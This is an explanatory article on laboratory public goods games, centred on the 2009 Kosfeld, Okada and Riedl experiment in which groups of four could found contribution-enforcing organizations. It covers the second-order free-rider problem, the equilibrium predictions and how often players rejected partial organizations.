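# Voluntary Founding of Contribution-Enforcing Organizations in Public Goods Experiments

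## Why is founding an enforcement body itself a problem of cooperation?

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who paid nothing for it. Economists use laboratory games to study how groups pay for such goods. Each player receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common project. In some of these experiments, players can first found an organization that makes its members contribute. Joining is voluntary, and the organization has no power over nonmembers. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, ran an often-cited experiment of this kind with groups of four. They had in mind bodies such as trade unions, whose arbitration boards enforce rules on members, and treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

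### The game without an organization

The standard version is the linear public goods game. Each of n players starts a round with an endowment of w points. Player i puts g_i of these into the common project and keeps the rest. The project then pays every player a points for each point in it, no matter who put it there, so player i earns

w − g_i + a · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n).

The number a is the marginal per capita return. Experimenters set it below 1, so that a player who gives a point gets back less than a point, and above 1/n, so that the group as a whole gets back more than a point. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, describe the same setup as a fund that the experimenter multiplies and splits equally; with four players and a = 0.4, the multiplier is 1.6.

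With those values and an endowment of 20 points, each player ends the round with 20 if nobody gives anything. If everybody gives everything, the project holds 80 points and pays each player 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player withholds while the other three give everything, the project holds 60 points and pays each player 0.4 × 60 = 24. The withholder also keeps the original 20 and ends with 44.

| Players who give all 20 points | Each giver earns | Each withholder earns | Group total |
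|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

A player who switches from giving to withholding saves 20 points and loses 8 in returns, for a net gain of 12 whatever the other three do. Each of the others also loses 8. Benefiting from others' contributions without contributing is called free riding. A player who cares only about money therefore gives nothing, and four such players end with 20 points each when they could have had 32. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes collective action in general the same way.

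Real players contribute more than this at first, but their contributions then fall. Kosfeld and colleagues had ten groups of four play this game for 20 rounds without the option of forming an organization. The average contribution was 12.4 points in the first round and 0.7 in the last. With a higher return of 0.65, contributions fell more slowly and were still about 7 points at the end. The usual explanation is that many people are willing to give as long as others do, and cut back once they see that some do not.

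This decline is not inevitable, though. Alsobay and colleagues ran public goods games with 7,100 participants under 360 different sets of rules, with groups of 2 to 20 players and returns from 0.06 to 0.7. In some games players could chat, and in some their money started out in the common fund. Even where players could not punish one another, contributions averaged 73 percent of the endowment. How much people give evidently depends a good deal on the set-up. But players in all of these games have an incentive to withhold, and a group that does not want to rely on goodwill alone needs a way to change that incentive.

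### What an enforcement body would add

One way to enforce contributions is to let players fine each other. Alsobay and colleagues compared each game with an otherwise identical one in which players could pay to take money from others. In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised giving from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment. But average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is a group that gives nothing and 1 is a group that gives everything, because each punishment cost both the punisher and the target. The effect also varied widely. In a second wave, punishment lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of rules and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 under another.

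A central body with a credible threat could avoid most of this waste. In the four-player example, withholding everything gains a player 12 points, so any certain penalty above 12 makes giving the better choice. If everyone then gives, the body never has to collect the penalty. The sociologist Pamela Oliver made the general argument in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980). Suppose a reward and a punishment each cost M per person. Rewarding k cooperators in a group of n costs M·k, while punishing the rest costs M·(n − k). When everybody cooperates, rewards cost the most and punishments cost only the upkeep of the threat. In the 2009 experiment, that upkeep was 2 points per round for the whole organization, while a group of four gained 48 points by going from no giving to full giving at the lower return.

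On these figures a group should want such a body. The trouble is who submits to it.

### The second-order free-rider problem

Suppose the players in the table now give only under an organization's rules. Ignoring the 2 points of upkeep, each of the four players earns 32 if they all join. If three join and the fourth stays out, the three earn 24 each and the outsider earns 44. The second-order free-rider problem is that everyone gains if an enforcement body exists, but each gains more if only the others found it and submit to it.

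The problem grew out of an argument about Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson held that self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone gives them a separate incentive, such as a benefit for contributing or a penalty for not contributing. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer objected in 1970 that providing this incentive raises the same problem. If it is irrational to contribute to the common cause, it should be just as irrational to spend one's own resources on getting others to contribute.

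Oliver agreed that rewarding or punishing others so that they cooperate provides a public good and is therefore open to free riding. She called it a higher-order decision about collective action. But she denied that this higher-order problem must be as hard as the original one, because its costs and benefits are different. A person may gain more from changing many people's behavior with a threat than the threat costs them, even if their own contribution to the cause would not have been worth making. When enforcement is not worthwhile on its own, a further incentive can sometimes make it so, though someone has to pay for that incentive. Her example is the workplace charity drive, in which organizers give business leaders luncheons and thank them in the newspaper so that they will press their employees to give.

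Toshio Yamagishi studied this question in a 1986 laboratory experiment. As Ramalingam et al. (2014) describe it in *An individualistic approach to institution formation*, players in a public goods game could voluntarily pay for a system of sanctions. The problem had its present name by 1989, when Heckathorn published *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*. He found cooperation at the second level surprisingly robust compared with cooperation at the first. His analysis also gave a useful role to hypocrites, who press others to contribute while holding back themselves.

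A model by Akira Okada, who later co-authored the 2009 experiment, points the other way. In *The Possibility of Cooperation in an n-Person Prisoners' Dilemma with Institutional Arrangements* (Okada 1993), players negotiate over an agency that will enforce an agreement to cooperate, and they create it by free consent. The probability that each player takes part in the negotiations falls towards zero as the group grows.

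Oliver's examples differ from Okada's model partly in whether the people facing sanctions have consented. Her strikers threaten strikebreakers who never agreed to strike. Enforcers like these have to worry about who will bear the burden of enforcing, but they don't need their targets' permission. Okada's agency does need it, and a player who prefers to stay free of the agency can decline to take part. The laboratory game of Kosfeld and colleagues extends Okada's model and keeps this feature, so the organization can sanction only its members.

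A player who withholds points in the basic game gains 12 whatever the others do, but one who refuses to join an organization gains only if the others go ahead without them. If the others drop the plan, everyone is back at 20. The temptation to stay out therefore depends on how confident the player is that the others will go ahead.

### Imposed, voted or joined

Whether founders can be exploited depends on how a group gets its enforcement body. In the simplest case, an outsider imposes it, such as a government or, in the laboratory, an experimenter who announces the rules. The players don't set up the body themselves, so there are no founders to exploit. Most of the older experiments on sanctions worked this way. We can learn from them whether enforcement raises contributions, but not whether people would have set it up.

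In *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of 39 experiments, Dannenberg and Gallier (2019) found that cooperation tends to be higher under rules that players chose than under the same kind of rules imposed by someone else. Cooperative people may be more likely to choose the rules, players also learn something about one another from the choice, and having a say may make them more willing to comply. But many groups never adopt the rules, and those groups often do badly, so Dannenberg and Gallier do not conclude that letting players choose rules works better than imposing them.

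Some groups choose by a vote that binds everyone, including those who vote no. In the four-player example, each player earns 32 points if the motion passes and 20 if it fails, and no one can earn the free rider's 44. Any costs of running the body usually fall on all players as well. Players can still reject a beneficial rule for other reasons. In a 2018 experiment that Dannenberg and Gallier review, Dal Bó and colleagues let groups of six decide on a fine that would have made cooperation each player's best choice and left players better off than mutual defection did. Only 46 percent of players voted for it. That failure looks more like misjudging the fine than like free riding, since the share of groups that adopted it rose from 55 to 90 percent when groups could choose again each round.

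A vote still leaves one way to free ride. If the body covers everyone but depends on voluntary payments, as Yamagishi's did, players can let others fund it. They cannot escape its rules, however, and in the table above most of the gain from staying out comes from being exempt from giving.

The remaining arrangement is a body that binds only those who join. Whether outsiders can exploit it depends on who receives the benefits. Dannenberg and Gallier call benefits local when they stay within a subgroup and global when they reach the whole population. Their survey classifies institutions by this distinction and by how people choose them, which gives four cases.

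| | Individuals join, and the rules bind only joiners | The group votes, and the rules bind everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Local benefits | Clubs, voluntary work teams. Outsiders miss the benefits. | Liability rules for all dealings within a society. Nobody can stay outside. |
| Global benefits | Treaties on climate or endangered species. Outsiders get the benefits without the duties. | A tax that pays for public infrastructure. Nobody can stay outside. |

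When only the members of a group share the returns from its project, people who stay out miss those returns. In a 2006 experiment described in the survey, Gürerk and colleagues let players choose each round between a plain public goods game and one with fines and rewards. Players shared the project only with those who had made the same choice, and they could see how both groups were doing. At first 37 percent chose the game with sanctions. By the last round 93 percent were in it and contributing nearly everything. Players would have had much less reason to move if those in the plain game had also received the returns from the other project.

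Only the treaty case, where players join individually and the benefits are global, lets a player benefit from the founders' contributions without being bound by their rules. Experiments in the two left-hand cells have different results. In the working-paper version of the survey, Dannenberg and Gallier averaged over the experimental treatments in each cell. With local benefits, the share of players who opted for the institution rose from 43 percent at their first choice to 84 percent at their last. With global benefits, it went from 51 to 49 percent. The whole gap cannot be attributed to the reach of the benefits, because the experiments differ in many other ways, including the kind of sanction on offer. But the gap fits the incentives, since players learn from experience that they miss out by not joining when benefits are local, and that outsiders earn more when benefits are global.

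Before Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, the few studies that let players choose their institutions gave them no chance to free ride on others' participation. In their experiment, which allowed this, groups of four usually founded the organization when all four players had offered to join. When only some had offered, groups usually rejected it, even if its members would have earned more than without it.

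## Which organizations would money-maximizing players found?

Kosfeld and colleagues worked out which organizations players would found if every player cared only about their own earnings, reasoned correctly and expected the same of the others. Their most specific prediction is that players would found the smallest organization whose members still profit from it, and everyone else would free ride. But the game has other equilibria, including one in which all players join and one in which nobody founds anything. Predicting which equilibrium the players will reach requires assumptions about how they vote.

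### The three stages

In the first stage, all players decide simultaneously whether to offer to join an organization. Those who offer are participants, and the others are outsiders for the rest of the round. In the second stage, the participants learn how many of them there are and vote simultaneously on whether to found the organization, which requires a unanimous yes. In the third stage, all players decide how much to contribute to the common project. If the vote passed, the participants are now members, and the organization fines any member who contributes less than the full endowment.

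In the model, a member's fine equals the amount they held back. This is more than they gain by holding it back, so members are better off contributing everything. Running the organization costs c points, which the members split equally, and nobody pays if the vote fails.

Offering to join carries limited risk, because a player who finds that too few others have offered can vote no and is then free to withhold like everyone else. The main drawback is that the player gives up the chance to be an outsider if the others go ahead.

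With s members who each give their full endowment w, and outsiders who give nothing, the payoffs are

member: a·s·w − c/s

outsider: w + a·s·w.

Members and outsiders get the same return from the project. Outsiders also keep their endowment w and do not pay the c/s that each member owes toward the running cost, so they earn w + c/s more than members.

### The smallest profitable organization

If there is no organization, nobody gives and everybody earns w. An organization is profitable if its members earn more than that:

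a·s·w − c/s > w.

The left-hand side rises with s, because each additional member adds a·w to everyone's return and takes on part of the cost. If an organization of one size is profitable, every larger one is too. A smallest profitable size, s*, therefore exists only if the grand organization, which includes every player in the group, is profitable. This requires c to be smaller than (a·n − 1)·n·w, the whole group's gain when everybody gives everything. Theỳ smallest profitable size can't be 1, since a lone member gets back less than they put in.

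The payoffs below are for the 2009 experiment's two returns, with groups of four, an endowment of 20 points and a running cost of 2.

| Members | Each member, a = 0.4 | Each outsider, a = 0.4 | Each member, a = 0.65 | Each outsider, a = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no organization) | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 28 | 11 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 23.33 | 44 | 38.33 | 59 |
| 4 | 31.50 | – | 51.50 | – |

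At the lower return, two members would earn 15 points each and would do better with no organization. Three members would earn 23.33 each, so s* = 3. At the higher return, two members would earn 25 each, so s* = 2. Any running cost below 12 points would give the same two thresholds. If the organization cost nothing to run, s* would be the smallest whole number above 1/a.

### Working back from the last stage

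Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction. They work out what players will do in the last stage, take that as given when they analyze the stage before it, and work back to the first stage. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could earn more by changing their own strategy from any point in the game onward, including points that the players never reach.

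The last stage is easy. Members give everything because of the fine, and everyone else gives nothing.

The vote can have more than one equilibrium. With three participants at a = 0.4, if two vote yes, the third earns 23.33 by voting yes and 20 by voting no, so a unanimous yes is an equilibrium. A unanimous no is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to yes can't overturn the other two votes. In the 2006 working paper, Kosfeld and colleagues prove that both outcomes are possible whenever there are at least s* participants. With fewer, the vote always fails, since any participant who could stop the organization would earn more by doing so.

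Many outcomes are possible because whether players offer to join depends on which votes they expect to pass. According to Proposition 1 of the 2009 paper, the game has an equilibrium for every organization size from s* to n, as well as equilibria with no organization. At a = 0.4 the organization can have three or four members, and at a = 0.65 it can have two, three or four.

For each size s from s* upward, the proof constructs an equilibrium in which participants vote yes if exactly s players have offered to join and no otherwise. None of the s participants wants to withdraw, because the organization would then fail and their earnings would drop to 20. No outsider wants to join, because that would also make the organization fail, and the outsider is better off while it exists. In the equilibrium without an organization, participants vote no whatever their number, so offering to join makes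 no difference and nobody has a reason to change their decision.

Players who want an organization therefore have to coordinate on its size and, unless it is to include everyone, on who stays out. With three members at a = 0.4, the outsider earns 44 and each member earns 23.33, so all four players would like to be the outsider. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a closely related model of treaties and describes the decision to join as a game of chicken, in which each country would rather stay out but would join if too few others did.

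Players who can't agree on who stays out might leave it to chance. Kosfeld and colleagues note that there is also an equilibrium of this kind, in which each player offers to join with some probability p and participants found every profitable organization. We can work out p for a single round at a = 0.4. If exactly two others have offered, joining gains a player 3.33 points, because it brings the organization into being. If all three others have offered, joining costs 12.50 points, because the organization would have existed anyway. Otherwise joining makes no difference. Players are willing to randomize only when the expected gain and loss are equal:

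3p²(1 − p) · 3.33 = p³ · 12.50.

This gives p = 4/9, so at least three of the four players offer to join only about 23 percent of the time. At a = 0.65, the same calculation gives p ≈ 0.36, and at least two players offer to join about 45 percent of the time. Without some way to coordinate, players would usually end up with no organization, even if they never turned down a profitable one.

### Why exactly s* members

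To narrow the possibilities, Kosfeld and colleagues look for strict equilibria, in which every player would do worse by changing their choice. In an equilibrium that isn't strict, some player could switch without doing worse, and so has little reason to stick to it. For example, when three participants all vote no, each could vote yes without changing the outcome.

If we rule out such votes, participants will found every organization with at least s* members. The decision to offer then has definite consequences, and the next table shows a player's earnings before and after changing that decision, with the other players' offers held fixed.

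| Players who have offered | One of them withdraws, a = 0.4 | One more offers, a = 0.4 | One of them withdraws, a = 0.65 | One more offers, a = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.50 → 44 | – | 51.50 → 59 | – |
| 3 | 23.33 → 20 | 44 → 31.50 | 38.33 → 46 | 59 → 51.50 |
| 2 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 23.33 | 25 → 20 | 46 → 38.33 |
| 1 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 25 |
| 0 | – | 20 → 20 | – | 20 → 20 |

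If all four players join, any one of them can withdraw and the other three will still go ahead. The one who leaves gains 12.50 points at the lower return and 7.50 at the higher one. In general, a player who leaves an organization that survives the departure gains (1 − a)·w + c/s. Leaving is no longer profitable at s* members, because every member is then pivotal, meaning that the organization would not form if that member refused to join. A member who leaves therefore falls back to 20 points. An outsider who joins at that size also loses. With one participant fewer than s*, some outsider gains by joining. With even fewer, no single player can change the outcome, so this is an equilibrium, but not a strict one.

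It follows that the game's only strict equilibrium size is s* (Proposition 2). Money-maximizing players should found organizations of three at a = 0.4 and of two at a = 0.65. The proposition does not determine which players will join.

This result doesn't quite follow from the published definitions of strictness. Kosfeld and colleagues require strictness in every stage game, including those the players never reach. Taken literally, that excludes every equilibrium at a = 0.4. With two participants at that return, the organization is unprofitable, and if both vote no, either could switch to yes without changing the outcome. A later paper, Detemple and Kosfeld's *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, requires strictness only along the path the players follow. Under that definition, though, the grand organization qualifies again, provided that everyone expects smaller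 ones to fail. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, also found the stage-by-stage requirement too strong for a game in which players get a second chance to join after a first attempt fails, because none of that game's equilibria satisfies it.

These problems don't seem serious to me as far as the prediction goes.

The result holds if we assume directly that participants accept every profitable organization and reject every unprofitable one, and require strictness only in the decision to join. The proof in the working paper relies on this voting pattern.

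Cartel theorists had already studied the same incentive. Members of a cartel cut their output to raise the price, while firms outside sell as much as they like at that price and earn more. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) called a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. An organization with s* members is stable in both senses. The paper proved that a stable cartel always exists when there is a finite number of identical firms, because a firm that leaves lowers the price it will then receive. In its worked example, the stable cartel has three members whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce, and concluded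 that they achieve little when many countries share a resource. Barrett's report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, *The economics of international agreements*, gives an example with ten identical countries that can cut pollution. Three of them sign, which raises total net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

The condition for s* helps explain such meager results. It does not depend on group size, so at a = 0.4 the predicted organization has three members whether the group has four people or a hundred. A higher return lowers s*, so players forgo more of the possible gain when the public good is more valuable. After running costs, the grand organization would raise the group's total earnings by 46 points at the lower return and by 126 at the higher one. The predicted organizations would raise them by 34 and 62 points, or about 74 and 49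 percent of the possible gain.

Barrett proved a general version of this for treaties in 1998. His model is a linear prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the notation of the public goods game, the stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above 1/a. He found that a large number of countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gain from it is small. The same is true of the four-player game. For s* to be 4, an organization of three must be unprofitable, which with a running cost of 2 requires a return of about 0.34 or less. At a return of 0.3, money-maximizing players should found the grand organization, but each would earn only 3.50 points more than with no organization.

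### The threat behind full membership

The grand organization gives the group its highest total at both returns and treats all players alike. Under Proposition 1 it can be an equilibrium, but only if each player believes that the organization would fail if they left. For it to fail, the other three would have to reject an organization that is profitable for them, which Kosfeld and colleagues call a disciplinary strategy.

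If the three remaining participants reject the smaller organization at a = 0.4, each gives up only 3.33 points, and the player who left gets 20 points instead of 44. At a = 0.65, each of the three gives up 18.33 points. The threat of rejection deters withdrawal in both cases if players believe it.

Players who care only about money have little reason to carry out the threat to vote no on a profitable organization. Voting no is weakly dominated, which means that voting yes never earns a participant less and sometimes earns them more. A participant's vote makes no difference if someone else votes no, because the organization then fails anyway, but if all the others vote yes, voting yes earns the participant 3.33 more points at the lower return. The threat can therefore be carried out in equilibrium only if at least two participants vote no, since a lone no voter would earn more by switching.

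Barrett's treaty model excludes threats like this one. He argues that because diplomats can talk to each other, a threat is credible only if the countries meant to carry it out could not do better together by dropping it. Three participants at a = 0.4 could do better by keeping their smaller organization. By this standard, the threat to abandon a smaller organization is credible only when that organization is unprofitable, and in that case the model predicts the grand organization anyway.

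The 2009 experiment repeated the game for 20 rounds in fixed groups, and the working paper proves that any sequence of the sizes allowed by Proposition 1 can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. For example, players at a = 0.4 might found three-member organizations and take turns as the outsider. Each would then average 28.50 points a round, not far below the 31.50 of the grand organization. If players at a = 0.65 took turns in two-member organizations, they would average 35.50, compared with 51.50 in the grand organization.

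Repetition can also give a money-maximizing player a reason to vote no. A participant who rejects a three-member organization at a = 0.4 loses 3.33 points in that round. If the outsider responds by joining in the next round, the participant earns 8.17 points more in it than in an organization of three. This reason doesn't apply in the last round, because the loss can't be recovered later. But a participant who minds earning less than an outsider may still prefer to vote no.

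## What did the 2009 experiment do and find?

Kosfeld and colleagues ran the experiment at the CREED laboratory of the University of Amsterdam. In the treatments IF40 and IF65, players could found organizations, and the returns were 0.4 and 0.65. The control treatments, PG40 and PG65, had the same returns, but players could not found organizations. If players founded the smallest organization that was profitable for its members, it would have three members in IF40 and two in IF65.

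The two founding treatments had 44 participants each (11 groups of four), PG40 had 40 (10 groups), and PG65 had 36 (9 groups). Nobody took part in more than one treatment. Groups stayed together for all 20 rounds, so anyone who turned down an organization played with the same three people again in the next round. Sessions lasted about two hours, and participants earned €23.90 on average.

### How the laboratory game worked

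The instructions did not use the words "organization" or "institution." Players were instead asked whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute their full endowment. This wording made them less likely to bring in their opinions of unions or treaties.

The laboratory game departs from the model in one respect. In the model, members decide how much to give under the threat of a fine. In IF40 and IF65, members' 20 points went into the project automatically once the vote passed, while outsiders learned the size of the organization and then gave whatever they liked. Kosfeld and colleagues made this change to study founding separately from enforcement. It also kept participants from voting no out of fear that fellow members would cheat.

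Kosfeld and colleagues checked whether this mattered by running an additional treatment, IF40+, with 52 people at the lower return. Members chose their own contributions, and the organization punished anyone who gave less than everything. Players learned more slowly, which the researchers attributed to the more complex decisions, but the results did not otherwise differ significantly from those of IF40. Detemple and Kosfeld cite the 2009 work when they treat automatic commitment as equivalent to sanctions. A comparison of 13 groups with 11 could easily miss a modest difference, and there was no such check at the higher return. Still, members should be in much the same position whether a fine makes full contribution their best choice or a rule makes it automatic.

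Right after making their own decision, players also had to assign a probability to each possible number of people in their group who had offered to join. They were paid for these guesses under a quadratic scoring rule. Players earned more the closer their probabilities came to what actually happened, and stating their true beliefs gave them the highest expected payment.

### Offers and votes

Each founding treatment had 11 groups playing 20 rounds, for a total of 220 cases. At least one player offered to join in all 220 cases in IF40 and in 216 in IF65. The participants then founded an organization in 95 of those cases in IF40 (43 percent) and 132 in IF65 (61 percent).

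That difference is not statistically significant. Four people who play together for 20 rounds influence one another, so Kosfeld and colleagues count each group as a single observation in their tests. With 11 groups per treatment, the tests can detect only large differences.

Most of the organizations were grand, meaning that all four players belonged to them. This was true of 79 of the 95 organizations in IF40 (83 percent) and 90 of the 132 in IF65 (68 percent). Only 16 percent of the organizations in IF40 and 11 percent in IF65 were exactly the predicted size.

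The next table shows how often the vote passed for each number of participants.

| Participants | Profitable in IF40? | Founded in IF40 | Profitable in IF65? | Founded in IF65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 of 7 (0%) | No | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| 2 | No | 1 of 34 (3%) | Yes | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| 3 | Yes | 15 of 65 (23%) | Yes | 22 of 59 (37%) |
| 4 (grand) | Yes | 79 of 114 (69%) | Yes | 90 of 99 (91%) |

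Participants refused most of the partial organizations that would have paid them, 50 of 65 in IF40 and 62 of 99 in IF65. In IF65, two participants founded an organization about as often as three did, although an organization of three would have paid its members far more. Founding rates rose sharply only when every group member took part.

Players were much more willing to offer to join an organization than to found one. They offered to join in 83 percent of their decisions in IF40 and 76 percent in IF65. But a single player who doesn't offer limits the group to a partial organization, and all four players offered in only 52 percent of cases in IF40 and 45 percent in IF65.

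Similarly, one no vote is enough to defeat an organization under the unanimity rule. In IF40, 50 of the 65 votes among three participants failed, but as few as 50 of the 195 individual decisions, or 26 percent, may have been against. For three participants in IF65, the minimum is 37 of 177, or 21 percent. The article reports the outcomes of the votes but not how each person voted, so the refusals could reflect either a general dislike of partial organizations or the objections of a few people.

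The grand organization also failed surprisingly often in IF40. In 35 cases, someone voted no even though all four players had offered to join and nobody could have free ridden on the others. Most of these failures came early.

### What players learned

In the first rounds of IF40, only one or two of the 11 groups founded an organization. By rounds 18 and 19, eight did. In IF65, the number rose from four in each of the first two rounds to all 11 in round 19. These counts come from Kosfeld and colleagues' 2006 working paper, which contains some detail they later cut from the article.

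The statistically clear part of the increase came from grand organizations, while the number of partial organizations showed no significant trend in either treatment. Over time, players also became more likely to approve a grand organization when everyone had offered to join. In the last five rounds, they approved it in 94 percent of 32 cases in IF40 and in 90 percent of 30 cases in IF65. The overall approval rate in IF40 was lower, at 69 percent, because these votes passed less often in the early rounds.

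The working paper also describes four groups, two from each treatment, that founded the grand organization most of the time. None had an organization in the first three rounds. They began founding grand organizations between rounds 4 and 8 and continued for at least four rounds. Then one player in each group stayed out, and the other three voted down the smaller organization and cut their contributions sharply. In three of the groups, that player offered to join again, and the grand organization returned in the next round. In the fourth, the first defection came in the last round, so the organization could not return.

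In these four groups, players followed the disciplinary strategy from the theory. But Kosfeld and colleagues picked the four from 22 groups as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern was.

In the last round of IF65, round 20, the number of organizations fell from eleven to six, and the number of grand organizations fell from six to three. The overall drop was statistically significant. Players who stayed out in that round did not have to fear that the others would withhold cooperation later, which may be why fewer organizations formed. In IF40, the decline in the last round was small and not significant.

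### Were the grand organizations accidents?

Players who aimed for the smallest profitable organization could have ended up in a grand one without planning to. If everyone in IF40 wanted an organization of three but nobody knew who would stay out, all four might offer to join. They could not then withdraw, and they would vote yes because an organization of four was still better than none.

If players randomized as in the equilibrium above, all four would happen to offer at once in about 4 percent of cases in IF40 and 2 percent in IF65. They actually did so in 52 and 45 percent of cases.

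The players' stated beliefs also count against this explanation. Someone who offered in IF40 hoping for a three-member organization should have expected two others to offer. On average, participants put a 65 percent probability on all four players offering and 22 percent on exactly three. In IF65, they put 61 percent on all four and 12 percent on exactly two, the predicted size of the organization there.

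These expectations took time to form. In the first round of IF40, participants put a 38 percent probability on four and 35 percent on three, so some may well have been aiming for a smaller organization. By the last round, they put 74 percent on four and 16 percent on three. In IF65, the probability they put on four rose from 42 to 71 percent.

Kosfeld and colleagues asked participants what they believed about others' offers to join, but not about their votes. A player interested only in money would have stayed out if they expected the other three to join and to go ahead without them, because a lone outsider earns more than a member of the grand organization. Participants who expected everyone to join and still offered to join themselves must have had another reason, such as a dislike of free riding or an expectation that the others would refuse to go ahead without them.

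Players could reasonably have expected the others to refuse to form an organization without them. Suppose a player in IF40 is sure that the other three will offer to join. If the player offers too, the vote passes 69 percent of the time and the player earns 31.50 points. If the player stays out, the others go ahead 23 percent of the time, and the outsider earns up to 44. When no organization formed, players contributed 4.2 points on average and earned about 22.5. Weighted by how often each outcome occurred, offering was worth about 28.7 points in IF40 and staying out about 27.5. In IF65, offering was worth 49.9 and staying out 43.1. These are averages over all groups and rounds, so the small gap in IF40 is weak evidence, but in IF65 the refusals made staying out clearly the worse choice.

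Those who stayed out in the first round don't look like calculating free riders either. They estimated a 45 percent chance in IF40 and a 42 percent chance in IF65 that nobody else would offer, so many of them apparently did not expect an organization they could exploit.

Kosfeld and colleagues accept that players, who couldn't talk to each other, may have coordinated on grand organizations partly because "everyone joins" was the obvious outcome to expect. This doesn't explain why three participants who had already offered to join would vote down an organization that would have increased their earnings, so Kosfeld and colleagues explain those votes by fairness.

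### Contributions and earnings

The option to found an organization raised contributions a great deal at the lower return, but it is less certain that it did so at the higher return.

| | IF40 | PG40 | IF65 | PG65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| Efficiency, all rounds | 51% | 25% | 70% | 62% |
| Efficiency, last six rounds | 62% | 9% | 77% | 52% |

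Efficiency here is the share of the possible gain that a group achieved. It is 100 percent only if everybody contributes everything without paying for an organization. A grand organization has a running cost, so it reaches 96 percent in IF40 and 98 percent in IF65.

At the lower return, the differences in contributions and efficiency are statistically significant. Players in IF40 began by giving less than those in PG40, but their giving rose from 9.8 points in the first round to 15.3 in round 18, while giving in PG40 fell almost to zero. IF40 moved ahead as more groups learned to found organizations and as players in the control groups became less willing to give.

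At the higher return, the overall difference in contributions could easily be chance (p = 0.48). Players in PG65 gave a lot without any organization, and up to round 14 the two treatments did not differ statistically. After that, giving declined in PG65 and held up in IF65, but the difference in rounds 15 to 20 was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). A longer game might have shown a clearer benefit from the option to found an organization.

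The overall average for IF65 also doesn't show that players may have given less when no organization formed than they would have with nothing to vote on. In those cases they gave 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in PG65, where there was no vote. The difference is marginally significant (p = 0.07). For IF40, the corresponding averages were 4.2 and 5.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

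Players who see someone stay out or vote no may expect less of one another, and so give less after a failed attempt to found an organization. The comparison can't establish this, because the groups that failed were not a random selection. They may have contained more uncooperative people, who would have given little in PG65 too. The timing of the failures doesn't explain the gap. Failures were more common in early rounds, when people in the control treatment gave more than they did later, so timing alone should have made giving after a failure look higher.

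Outsiders contributed more than the theory assumes. According to the working paper, they gave an average of 5.4 points in IF40 and 10.1 in IF65 when other players had bound themselves, compared with 3.9 and 7.2 when no organization existed. So others' commitment did not lead outsiders to cut their contributions, and may even have led them to give more.

This generosity changed how much a partial organization was worth. If the one outsider gives the average amount, each member of a three-member organization earns about 25.5 points in IF40 and 44.9 in IF65, which is more than the theory predicts. But players also earned more than 20 points without an organization, averaging about 22.5 in IF40 and 33.6 in IF65, because they usually gave something anyway. So founding a three-member organization gained each member roughly 3 points in IF40 and 11 in IF65. The theoretical gains, which assume that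 nobody gives voluntarily, are 3.33 and 18.33. Players who refused a partial organization in IF65 therefore gave up less than the theory implies, but they still gave up real money.

### How far "all or nothing" fits

Participants in IF40 voted in a fairly all-or-nothing way, approving 69 percent of grand organizations and 15 percent of partial ones. Many of the partial organizations they rejected would have lost them money anyway.

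It is less accurate for the organizations groups ended up with. Partial organizations made up 17 percent of those founded in IF40 and 32 percent in IF65, and nearly all of them were profitable. The exceptions were one pair in IF40 and five cases in IF65 where one participant went ahead alone, perhaps hoping others would give too.

The phrase fits worst in the later rounds of IF65. The article reports the percentage of organizations that were grand in rounds 16 to 20 and how often grand organizations passed. We can reconstruct the number of each outcome from these percentages.

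| Outcome | IF40, all rounds | IF40, rounds 16–20 | IF65, all rounds | IF65, rounds 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand organization | 79 (36%) | 30 (55%) | 90 (41%) | 27 (49%) |
| Partial organization | 16 (7%) | 5 (9%) | 42 (19%) | 18 (33%) |
| No organization | 125 (57%) | 20 (36%) | 88 (40%) | 10 (18%) |
| Total cases | 220 | 55 | 220 | 55 |

In the last five rounds of IF65, all four players offered to join in 30 of the 55 cases. In the other 25, at least one player stayed out, but groups still founded an organization in 18 (72 percent). Over the first 15 rounds, groups did so in about a quarter of such cases. In round 19, all eleven groups had an organization, and five of the organizations were partial.

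Over the whole experiment, participants rejected smaller organizations most of the time, as Kosfeld and colleagues write, but by the end of IF65 they were accepting most of them. The reconstruction rests on a small number of groups, and the same few may have founded a partial organization round after round. Still, at least five of the eleven groups were willing to found one, so the refusals at the higher return look less like a fixed principle than the averages suggest. Some players may have given up on getting everyone to join and accepted a partial organization instead.

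Nothing similar happened at the lower return. In the last five rounds of IF40, groups founded an organization in only five of the 23 cases where someone stayed out.

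## Why do people turn down partial organizations that would pay them?

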